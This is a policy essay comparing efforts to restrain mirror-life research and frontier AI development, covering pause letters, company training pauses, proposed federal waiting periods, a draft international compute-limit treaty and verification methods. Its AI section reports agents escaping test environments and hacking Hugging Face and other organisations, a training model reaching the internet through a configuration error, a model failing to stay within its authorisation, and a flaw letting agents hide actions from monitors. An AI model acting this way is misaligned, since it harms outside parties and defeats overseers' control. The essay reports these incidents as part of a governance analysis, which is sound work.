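That month the research organisation RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). The strategy recommends that the United States work with other scientific powers, "especially China", and promise clearly never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. It also advises officials to avoid statements that could start a competition. It argues that a secret defensive programme would be a particularly bad idea, because rivals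 might mistake it for an attempt to build a weapon. The United States raised the same suspicion when it built copies of Soviet germ bombs.

On 28 and 29 September 2026, scientists met in Singapore to discuss the evidence and develop recommendations for governance. Scientists from the National University of Singapore, which co-hosted the meeting, wrote afterwards that there was still no binding worldwide ban and no consensus on how early in the research to set a firm limit.

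### The case against broad limits

The Chinese biologist Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, is among those who consider the danger remote and worry that broad limits would harm useful research. Participants at a Geneva discussion organised by the foundation GESDA raised similar concerns. The foundation's account, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), describes mirror bacteria as something that "may never be built", whereas mirror molecules already have promising uses in medicine, manufacturing and cleaning up pollution. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the foundation, argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping framework designed to anticipate every danger.

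The objection has some force, because rules against mirror bacteria would apply to research happening now. Speakers at a workshop summarised by the US National Academies said that mirror molecules offered significant opportunities and few risks. They also said that making even an ordinary artificial cell was a significant technical challenge. If mirror cells turn out to be impossible or harmless, a broad ban would sacrifice medicines without preventing any harm.

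GESDA's account also covers the recent campaign's funding, and associates the campaign with philanthropies linked to longtermism, a movement that gives great weight to humanity's distant future. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund helps the people who wrote the original article hold scientific meetings. It also provides the secretariat for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, which is preparing policy recommendations. Two of the working group's four co-chairs, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the article. These ties are a good reason to want outside reviews like the German one, but they do not show that the biology is wrong.

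The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, and few people now defend making the bacteria. They would most plausibly be used to produce mirror-image drugs, which chemists can already make without them. NTI's *Risky Business* says mirror life has no practical benefit. The UK government's *Mirror life* reports that participants at a government roundtable in January 2025 also wanted a clear distinction between individual mirror molecules and anything that can replicate itself.

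### Where the line should fall

A ban on living mirror cells alone would leave nearly all useful research untouched. But a laboratory could legally complete every step except the last, leaving little work for anyone who wanted to break the ban. Kalra and colleagues warn that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, so regulators could not wait for a mirror cell before tightening the rules.

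A ban on research aimed at making mirror bacteria would apply earlier. Fady considers this the obvious starting point and has been disappointed that major scientific bodies have not adopted it. It would restrict honest scientists little, since most of them have no such aim. Its weakness is that, like the Biological Weapons Convention, it depends on intention, and two laboratories could do identical work for different reasons.

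Adamala and colleagues therefore also recommended preventing the production, for any purpose, of a complete mirror genome, an equivalent set of genes, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell. Drug research does not need a complete set of either genes or proteins, so little would be lost under this restriction.

The hardest disagreement is over the mirror ribosome. Cells make proteins in ribosomes, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins for medicine without any living cell. It could also bring mirror life closer. According to WHO, some scientists regard the mirror ribosome as a red line. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody then put it into an organism or a synthetic cell. That condition would keep the medical benefit, but every laboratory that later obtained the ribosome would have to follow it.

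Stopping research earlier forbids more useful work. A physical scientist affiliated with RAND wrote in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* that an early stop might seem excessive for an ordinary hazard but "may be a necessary trade-off" for mirror life. The Singapore scientists suggest increasing scrutiny in stages as research approaches a replicating organism. This would avoid banning useful work too soon, but someone would have to notice when research had passed each stage. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* finds no established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict and which to monitor.

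The definition is at least clearer than those for gain-of-function research, because applying it doesn't require predicting how an experiment will turn out. A chemist can determine whether a molecule is the mirror form, but it is harder to establish what the molecule is for. A rule about specific components would therefore be easier to check than one about purposes.

### Joy's remedy under favourable conditions

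This is relinquishment in Joy's sense, because the scientists object to self-replication, as he did, and want to stop the work before it yields a product. They avoided one of his main difficulties by naming what to give up. They also spoke earlier than the atomic physicists could. As Cuéllar and colleagues note, the United Nations took up atomic energy in January 1946, after the bomb had destroyed two cities.

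The incentives also favor abstention unusually strongly. Few laboratories have the necessary skills, no company is known to be racing to sell mirror bacteria, and the expected benefits are small. A government that accepts the warning has no reason to make the organism even if a rival does, since a second one would protect nobody. In the two-player game described earlier, abstaining would then be the better choice whatever the other side did. Kalra and colleagues can therefore recommend that the United States promise unconditionally not to make mirror bacteria. Such a promise was much harder to defend for the hydrogen bomb.

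This reasoning applies only to people who believe the warning. Kalra and colleagues list others who might go ahead because they reject the warning, think they could control the organism, or think it would make a usable weapon. Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody pursuing mirror bacteria in October 2025, and the authors Ireland consulted did not believe anyone was. But Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. They do not say in their summary whether any still do.

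The restraint would also have to last indefinitely. A participant in Geneva asked how the rest of the world could hold the capable countries to account if there were only twelve. Suppose mirror life has become possible and each of the twelve independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attempting it in any year. The chance that at least one tries within 30 years is about 30%. The UN board expects continued progress to reduce the cost and bring in more actors, which would raise that chance.

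Enforcement would therefore have to start with supplies and money, while the work is still difficult. Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA. Ordinary biological research rarely uses these, so an unusual order should stand out more than one for common laboratory equipment. The Singapore scientists also want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Drug researchers would still buy some of the same materials, and a government could make its own, so inspectors or colleagues would need a way to follow up on suspicious cases.

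Hardly any of this is compulsory yet. The American rule restricts federal grants, and many of the funding restrictions adopted so far do not cover private money. Ireland reports that RAND has considered a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention, which would give the commitment a legal form. But a company that made mirror bacteria to manufacture a drug could claim the convention's exception for peaceful purposes, even though a leak from its factory might do as much damage as a weapon.

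## Artificial intelligence: calls to pause, actual pauses and how to check one

Artificial intelligence has few of the features that make mirror bacteria easy to give up. Companies already sell it, customers want it, and each developer fears that a rival will build a stronger version first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next major model by at least six weeks.

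### The calls for restraint

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts could audit. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI the same month.

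No major developer announced a pause and no government ordered one. That April, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. OpenAI may therefore have met the letter's terms for a while without agreeing to them, but outsiders had no way to check.

A second, shorter statement followed in October 2025, and tens of thousands of people signed it. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The ban would have no fixed end date, so it is closer to Joy's relinquishment than a six-month pause is, but the signatories did not say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

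The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* has the signatures of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, who would have to carry out any pause. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a pause possible, but did not ask for a pause itself.

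Amodei (2026) went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that safety work could keep up. He wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

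### What the companies stopped

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's dangers exceeded its safeguards. It dropped the promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

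Accidents did more than promises to bring about the pauses that followed. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. The agents broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability on the company's scale.

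OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company first stopped running its strongest models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then resumed this work in stages. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. The new monitoring, which continued after the pause, used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored.

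The new controls soon failed. On 20 September a model in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents look for other ways out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside world. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped. In a change that may matter more than the pause, OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access.

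OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still named it as a model the company was holding back. Withholding a model from release protects the public from its misuse, but the model still exists, and the attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI.

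Anthropic had similar accidents. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The November postponement was different because, according to Amodei, no incident caused it. The postponement affects pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

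| | What stopped | How long | Trigger | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, summer** | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI staff |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Breaches of three organisations | Anthropic staff |
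| **OpenAI, September** | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet | OpenAI staff |
| **OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra** | Public release | Still withheld on 18 November | Poor results in safety tests | Anyone, since the model is not on sale |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining of the next major model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Anthropic staff |

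Outsiders learned the dates of the training pauses from the companies, sometimes long afterwards. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier. The closest thing to an inspection was a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review is good evidence that outsiders with access can find problems a company has missed, but it did not establish whether any training run had stopped.

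The companies had good reasons to pause for their own protection, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits or new laws. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence of whether they would stop for a danger that had not yet embarrassed them. Anthropic's November delay is better but still limited evidence. Smaller experiments have continued, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if progress on security was still unsatisfactory in January.

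### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also proposed federal legislation. His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, which then build better ones. He thinks today's models cannot do this without people but might soon be able to. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of the essay, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to develop future models if it advances the frontier, except for safety research. It also reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

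Such a rule would slow a fast cycle much more than a slow one. If each model took 120 days to produce its successor, a 60-day wait would cut the number of generations a year from about three to two. If each took only 30 days, the same wait would cut it from about 12 to four. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The real effect would be smaller than in these examples, because older models could continue the research while the new one waited.

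A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. A waiting period is easier to administer than such limits, because an auditor can compare two dates, whereas there is no agreed scale for intelligence above the human level.

Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had not explained who would control the officials enforcing such a law. He also thought that established companies with large legal departments would write the rules to keep out newcomers. This second objection is weaker against rules that apply only to the most advanced models, since few newcomers could afford to build one. But an agency that could stop a company's research would need oversight.

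Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risks very small but doesn't show it. Anthropic says it sets an example of responsible practice that other companies copy. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic also encourages them to race by racing to superintelligence itself, and that its standards remain "woefully inadequate". The disagreement affects how useful a six-week delay would be. Better security could prevent the theft of a model or another break-in within that time, but six weeks will hardly help if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

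### Whether slowing down makes sense

Katja Grace, who also studied Szilard's campaign for secrecy, made one of the best-known arguments for slowing AI in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She observed that societies often hold back technologies that somebody could profit from, such as nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning, yet many people who feared AI dismissed slowing it as hopeless. She also argued that slowing AI did not require a world treaty, since researchers could refuse dangerous projects and governments could regulate them.

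Grace also denied that rivals are bound to race. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) she compared developers to people crossing thin ice towards treasure. Anyone who runs may break the ice under everybody, so it makes little sense to run just because a neighbour might. Fear of the other side can still start a race that both would prefer to avoid, as in the version of the two-player game where neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause. Hatz found broad agreement among scholars that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy. But countries and companies also race for markets and prestige.

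How hard a developer should race depends a good deal on how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be. Suppose two developers would have equal chances of winning if both were careful, with a 5% chance of disaster. If one of them rushed, it would certainly win, but the chance of disaster would be 20%. If a developer values its own safe victory at 1, disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at v, being careful is worth 0.95 × (1 + v)/2 and rushing is worth 0.8. Being careful is therefore better when v exceeds about 0.68. A company that thinks its rival would do nearly as well should slow down, but a government that regards a Chinese victory as almost as bad as disaster should rush. So people who agree about the technical danger can still disagree about a pause.

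The size of the lead also matters. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks would use up 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

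Google released four advanced Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its staff had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Most of this happened before Anthropic announced its delay, so it is not evidence that Google took advantage of the delay, but it does show that Anthropic's competitors were still developing advanced models. Anthropic would probably lose customers as well as time if it paused for longer.

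Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could help to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentioned that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 7 million every six weeks. If AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, and a six-week pause delayed all the cures by six weeks, about 3.5 million people, or 0.04% of the world's population, would die because of the pause. Counting only people alive today, the pause would save as many lives on average as it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.04 percentage points. Both assumptions about the cures tend to overstate the deaths from delay, so the required reduction is probably smaller. But nobody can show that a given six-week pause reduces the risk even by that much.

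Some supporters of AI development would prefer to keep going and slow down only when danger is close. According to Hatz, Toby Ord objects to this because he expects leaks like those from the Manhattan Project to keep rival AI teams close behind the leader. The leader would then have very little time for safety work when it most needed that time.

### What governments have agreed

The American government opposes a compulsory slowdown of AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump called for care with the technology's "bad elements" but added, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). SI, short for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI in general.

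The administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord. An auditor could in principle confirm that a company had paused, but the accord sets no limit on training, so it gives no company reason to expect its rivals to pause too.

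The United States and China have meanwhile begun to discuss the risks. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed to hold a regular dialogue after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in September. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, but China wrote "AI" where the United States wrote "SI".

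Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In an interview afterwards, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By Bessent's account, AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Chinese state media reported that Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

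None of this restricts what either country may develop, but the warning channel could be valuable. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

The United States also continues to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, describes the restrictions as a source of new friction. They may slow China, but they make a joint pause harder to negotiate. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to the other. Xi promotes open-source AI, which poorer countries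 can use cheaply, but once a developer has published a model, nobody can reliably recall the copies.

### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Their November 2025 draft is among the most complete proposals for a coordinated halt. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition, govern the agreement through an executive council and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last as long as safety requires, potentially decades.

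The draft limits training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model:

- up to 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without approval
- between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the coalition must approve and monitor the training
- above 10^24 operations, training is forbidden

The upper limit is stricter than a freeze at present levels. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and neither was the most advanced model of 2025. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they describe their numbers as best guesses.

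To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, move them to monitored sites and track new ones from the factory. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half its peak speed in a common number format, an H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second. Sixteen of them would reach the lower limit in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the upper one. The cap would therefore not affect small laboratories and hobbyists, but it would make a large secret project very slow unless its owners could assemble many such clusters.

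The draft would also ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

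The coalition would start with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions to deal with countries that stayed outside or cheated. If these failed, its members could disrupt the dangerous project. Sanctions might work on a small state, but disruption is the most dangerous part of the plan because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and an attack on either one's data centres could start a war. Hatz describes a related proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who think the threat of such sabotage could itself deter a country from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Deterrence requires each side to recognise a forbidden project in time and not to mistake a permitted project for a forbidden one.

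Scher and colleagues acknowledge most of the drawbacks of their agreement. It would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and inspectors might learn secrets. A government could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They answer that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom much more. This answer will persuade only readers who think that superintelligence is near and that its makers could control it, but the main argument for the agreement is that its makers could not control it. Another reply is that inspections could have narrow legal limits and oversight by several countries, which holds whether or not a superintelligence could be controlled.

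They also concede that there is no political will for the plan, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with measures that increase trust and openness. The American-Chinese warning channel resembles such a first stage, though neither government has presented it as one. They cite the international protocol against lasers designed to blind people as a precedent for banning a weapon early. Armies lost little by accepting that ban, because they had many other weapons, and no company's income depended on blinding lasers.

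### What outsiders can see

Chips are the most promising thing to count. A few companies make the most advanced ones, using equipment and memory that also come from very few suppliers. Hatz notes that several scholars compare chips to the uranium and plutonium in a nuclear programme. Chips are easier to check in one respect, because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number, like the fuel assemblies at a power reactor.

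Large data centres are also hard to hide. At the speed assumed above, a company would need about 26,000 H100s to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, these would draw around 36 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling plant, and the electricity company knows who is using the power. A run of 10^24 operations over the same period needs only about 260 chips and roughly as much power as a large supermarket, so neither a photograph nor an electricity bill would reveal much.

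Chips already sold leave a serious gap in any check on a pause. If the world had 10 million H100s and governments found 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could carry out almost four runs of 10^26 operations at once. Scher and colleagues therefore reject plans that track only new chips. They also think voluntary reporting would fail, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They would combine sales records with intelligence, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, so an AI agreement would need to make them routine.

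Even when inspectors know where a chip is, they cannot easily tell from outside whether it is training a new model or running an old one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. If one method failed or a government tampered with it, the others might still reveal cheating. But Baker and colleagues warn that some of the technology has yet to be built or properly tested. Until it is, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the machines, which would bring them close to company secrets and perhaps military ones. Inspections of biological and chemical sites also risk exposing secrets.

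Scattered computers are harder to find than a single large site. Developers usually keep their chips together because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but this is becoming less necessary. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The training took about 6 × 10^22 operations by a standard formula, which is above the draft agreement's lower limit and well below its upper one. Prime Intellect did this openly, and a much larger project would be slower and would involve more people who might talk. Still, inspectors who looked only for giant buildings would miss it.

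New ideas are the hardest thing to detect when checking a pause. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from a 2017 paper whose models were trained on a single machine with eight chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the design reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. A similar discovery could come from a permitted cluster, or from someone working with pen and paper.

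Their plan to interview researchers also assumes that people do the research. By late 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. If agents take over the experiments as well, a secret project will need fewer skilled people, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues recognised that once a model could automate much of AI research, an agreement would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. They believed their draft would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but it becomes less sufficient as models get closer to doing that research.

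### Why a fixed limit decays

Safeguards inspectors can treat 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb year after year. A limit on training compute does not keep its meaning in the same way, because researchers find methods that achieve the same result with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the number needed falls threefold each year. If a model needs C operations now, then after t years it needs

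C / 3^t.

The table applies this to a model that needs 10^25 operations today and shows how far the draft's limits would have to fall to stay equally strict.

| Years from now | Operations the model needs | Upper limit of equal strictness | Chip cap of equal strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10^25 | 10^24 | 16 |
| **1** | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| **2** | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
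| **3** | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| **5** | 4.1 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 |

A model ten times over the upper limit today would become legal in just over two years if the limit stayed the same. Governments could keep lowering it, but after three years an equally strict cap would amount to less than one H100, and they would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research, which they otherwise consider a bad idea.

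The threefold figure is uncertain. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If halving took 14 months, the model in the table would still need 1.7 × 10^24 operations after three years and would remain illegal, whereas if it took five months, the model would need less than 7 × 10^22.

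Some evidence also suggests that small projects benefit less from algorithmic progress than large ones. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested major improvements in small models and found much smaller gains than the historical estimate implies. They attribute most of the difference to methods, above all the transformer, whose advantage grows with computing power. If they are right, a low limit on computing power would lose its effect more slowly than the table suggests, because it would keep everyone at the scale where such methods help least.

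A partly successful research ban would help too. If it cut yearly progress from a factor of 3 to about 1.7, the model in the table would take a little over four years, instead of two, to fall below the limit. Governments could use the extra time to improve inspections or lower the limit gradually. But a sudden discovery on the scale of the transformer could eliminate most of that time. Because research is hard to observe, governments might not learn of the discovery until somebody had trained a model with it.

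## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, the biologists of 1974 waited seven months, and the United States has done without biological weapons for 57 years. The table compares the eight cases. Its entries for benefits and visibility are rough judgements, since nobody has measured either on a common scale.

| | Who decided | Benefit forgone | Capable actors | Visibility of cheating | Duration | Result |
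|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic physics, 1939–50** | Physicists and journal reviewers, then Truman | Small for delayed papers, large for the hydrogen bomb | A few laboratories, then two governments | High | Weeks in 1939, longer from 1940 | Pact of 1939 failed, censorship of 1940 held, hydrogen bomb built |
| **Biological weapons** | Nixon, then states by treaty | Small for a nuclear power | Many states | Very low | Since 1969 | United States stopped, Soviet Union cheated |
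| **Nuclear and chemical weapons** | Governments, some under pressure | Large for nuclear, smaller for chemical | Dozens of states | High for declared material, low for the rest | Since 1968 and 1997 | Nine nuclear states, most chemical stocks destroyed, some cheating |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Scientists | Small, since work was only postponed | Few laboratories | Moderate | Seven months | Held as far as anyone knows |
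| **Influenza and coronavirus research** | Researchers, then the American government | Disputed | Few laboratories at first | Moderate with public money, low without | One year, three years, then a ban in 2026 | Pauses ended and work resumed, ban too new to judge |
| **Cloning and heritable editing** | Governments and scientific bodies | Small for most families | Many clinics | Low | Since 1997 and 2015 | No confirmed clone, three edited children |
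| **Mirror bacteria** | Researchers, then funders | Very small | Nobody yet | Moderate | Since 2024 | Too early to judge |
| **Artificial intelligence** | Each company separately | Very large | A few companies | Low for a pause, high for a giant data centre | Days to weeks | No joint pause |

### Five explanations of success

Restraint should be easiest when the people abstaining lose little. This explains mirror bacteria, human cloning and the American decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 well. It also helps to explain why most countries did without nuclear weapons, since many could rely on an ally's. The Soviet biological programme fits worst. Germ weapons added little to either superpower's strength, yet the Soviet Union built an industry to produce them while the United States gave them up. Governments act on the benefit they expect, and Soviet officials expected more, partly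 because they believed the Americans had never stopped.

A small number of capable actors should also help, because fewer people have to agree. In 1940 Breit could censor American fission research through a handful of editors. But Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb when only two governments had tested even an atomic bomb. Having few parties makes a bargain easier to negotiate but doesn't give them a reason to want one. Many fertility clinics could attempt heritable editing, yet only one researcher is known to have started a pregnancy with edited embryos.

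Restraint can fail even when everyone can see a breach, which suggests that hidden cheating is not the main problem. Detection deters only those who expect a penalty. The fission pact of 1939 is the clearest example. Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature*, where any physicist could read the paper, and nobody could do anything about it. Inspectors also caught North Korea early, but that did not stop it.

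Control of funding worked well for recombinant DNA because university biologists depended on grants. It explains restraint least well in heritable editing, where the American start-ups use private money but none is known to have started a pregnancy. The legal block on trials and the method's poor safety more likely explain their restraint. Control of funding also works only if the funder wants restraint. The Soviet state controlled its scientists' money and used it to develop biological weapons in violation of the treaty.

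The last explanation is a shared belief in the danger, which Joy hoped to create with his essay. It fits artificial intelligence worst. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 that developers should slow down, but the companies have not stopped together. The mirror-bacteria researchers could act on their belief without losing much, while an AI developer that acted alone on a similar belief would lose customers and perhaps the lead.

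Of the five explanations, low benefit fits the cases best, despite the large Soviet exception. But eight cases are too few to separate the explanations properly, because five explanations that each either apply or don't can combine in 32 ways. Several also tend to apply together, since a technology that few people want attracts few developers and little private money. A longer list of cases might help.

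### Maas's list of untaken paths

Matthijs Maas has been compiling a list of candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. In an online comment, he put the total at about 160 and said that many needed much more analysis. His Verfassungsblog essay sorts a sample of them by motive.

Some technologies arrived late. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity earlier. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Political or bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the first Soviet intercontinental missiles. Early enthusiasm for other approaches to AI may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's models, by decades. Maas does not attribute any of these delays to fear of a catastrophe.

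Fear for human survival was a motive only among the technologies that people considered and then dropped, and even there it was not the only one. Concern about risk and treaty commitments kept the United States from pursuing several exotic ways of delivering nuclear weapons. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Risk and cost together ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet that posed no threat to human survival.

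Some of the 160 cases are doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of American electric cars in the early twentieth century to a preference for petrol cars, which were seen as more masculine and better suited to touring. Weak batteries are a simpler explanation. The cases therefore need further investigation before anyone can use them to estimate how often restraint succeeds.

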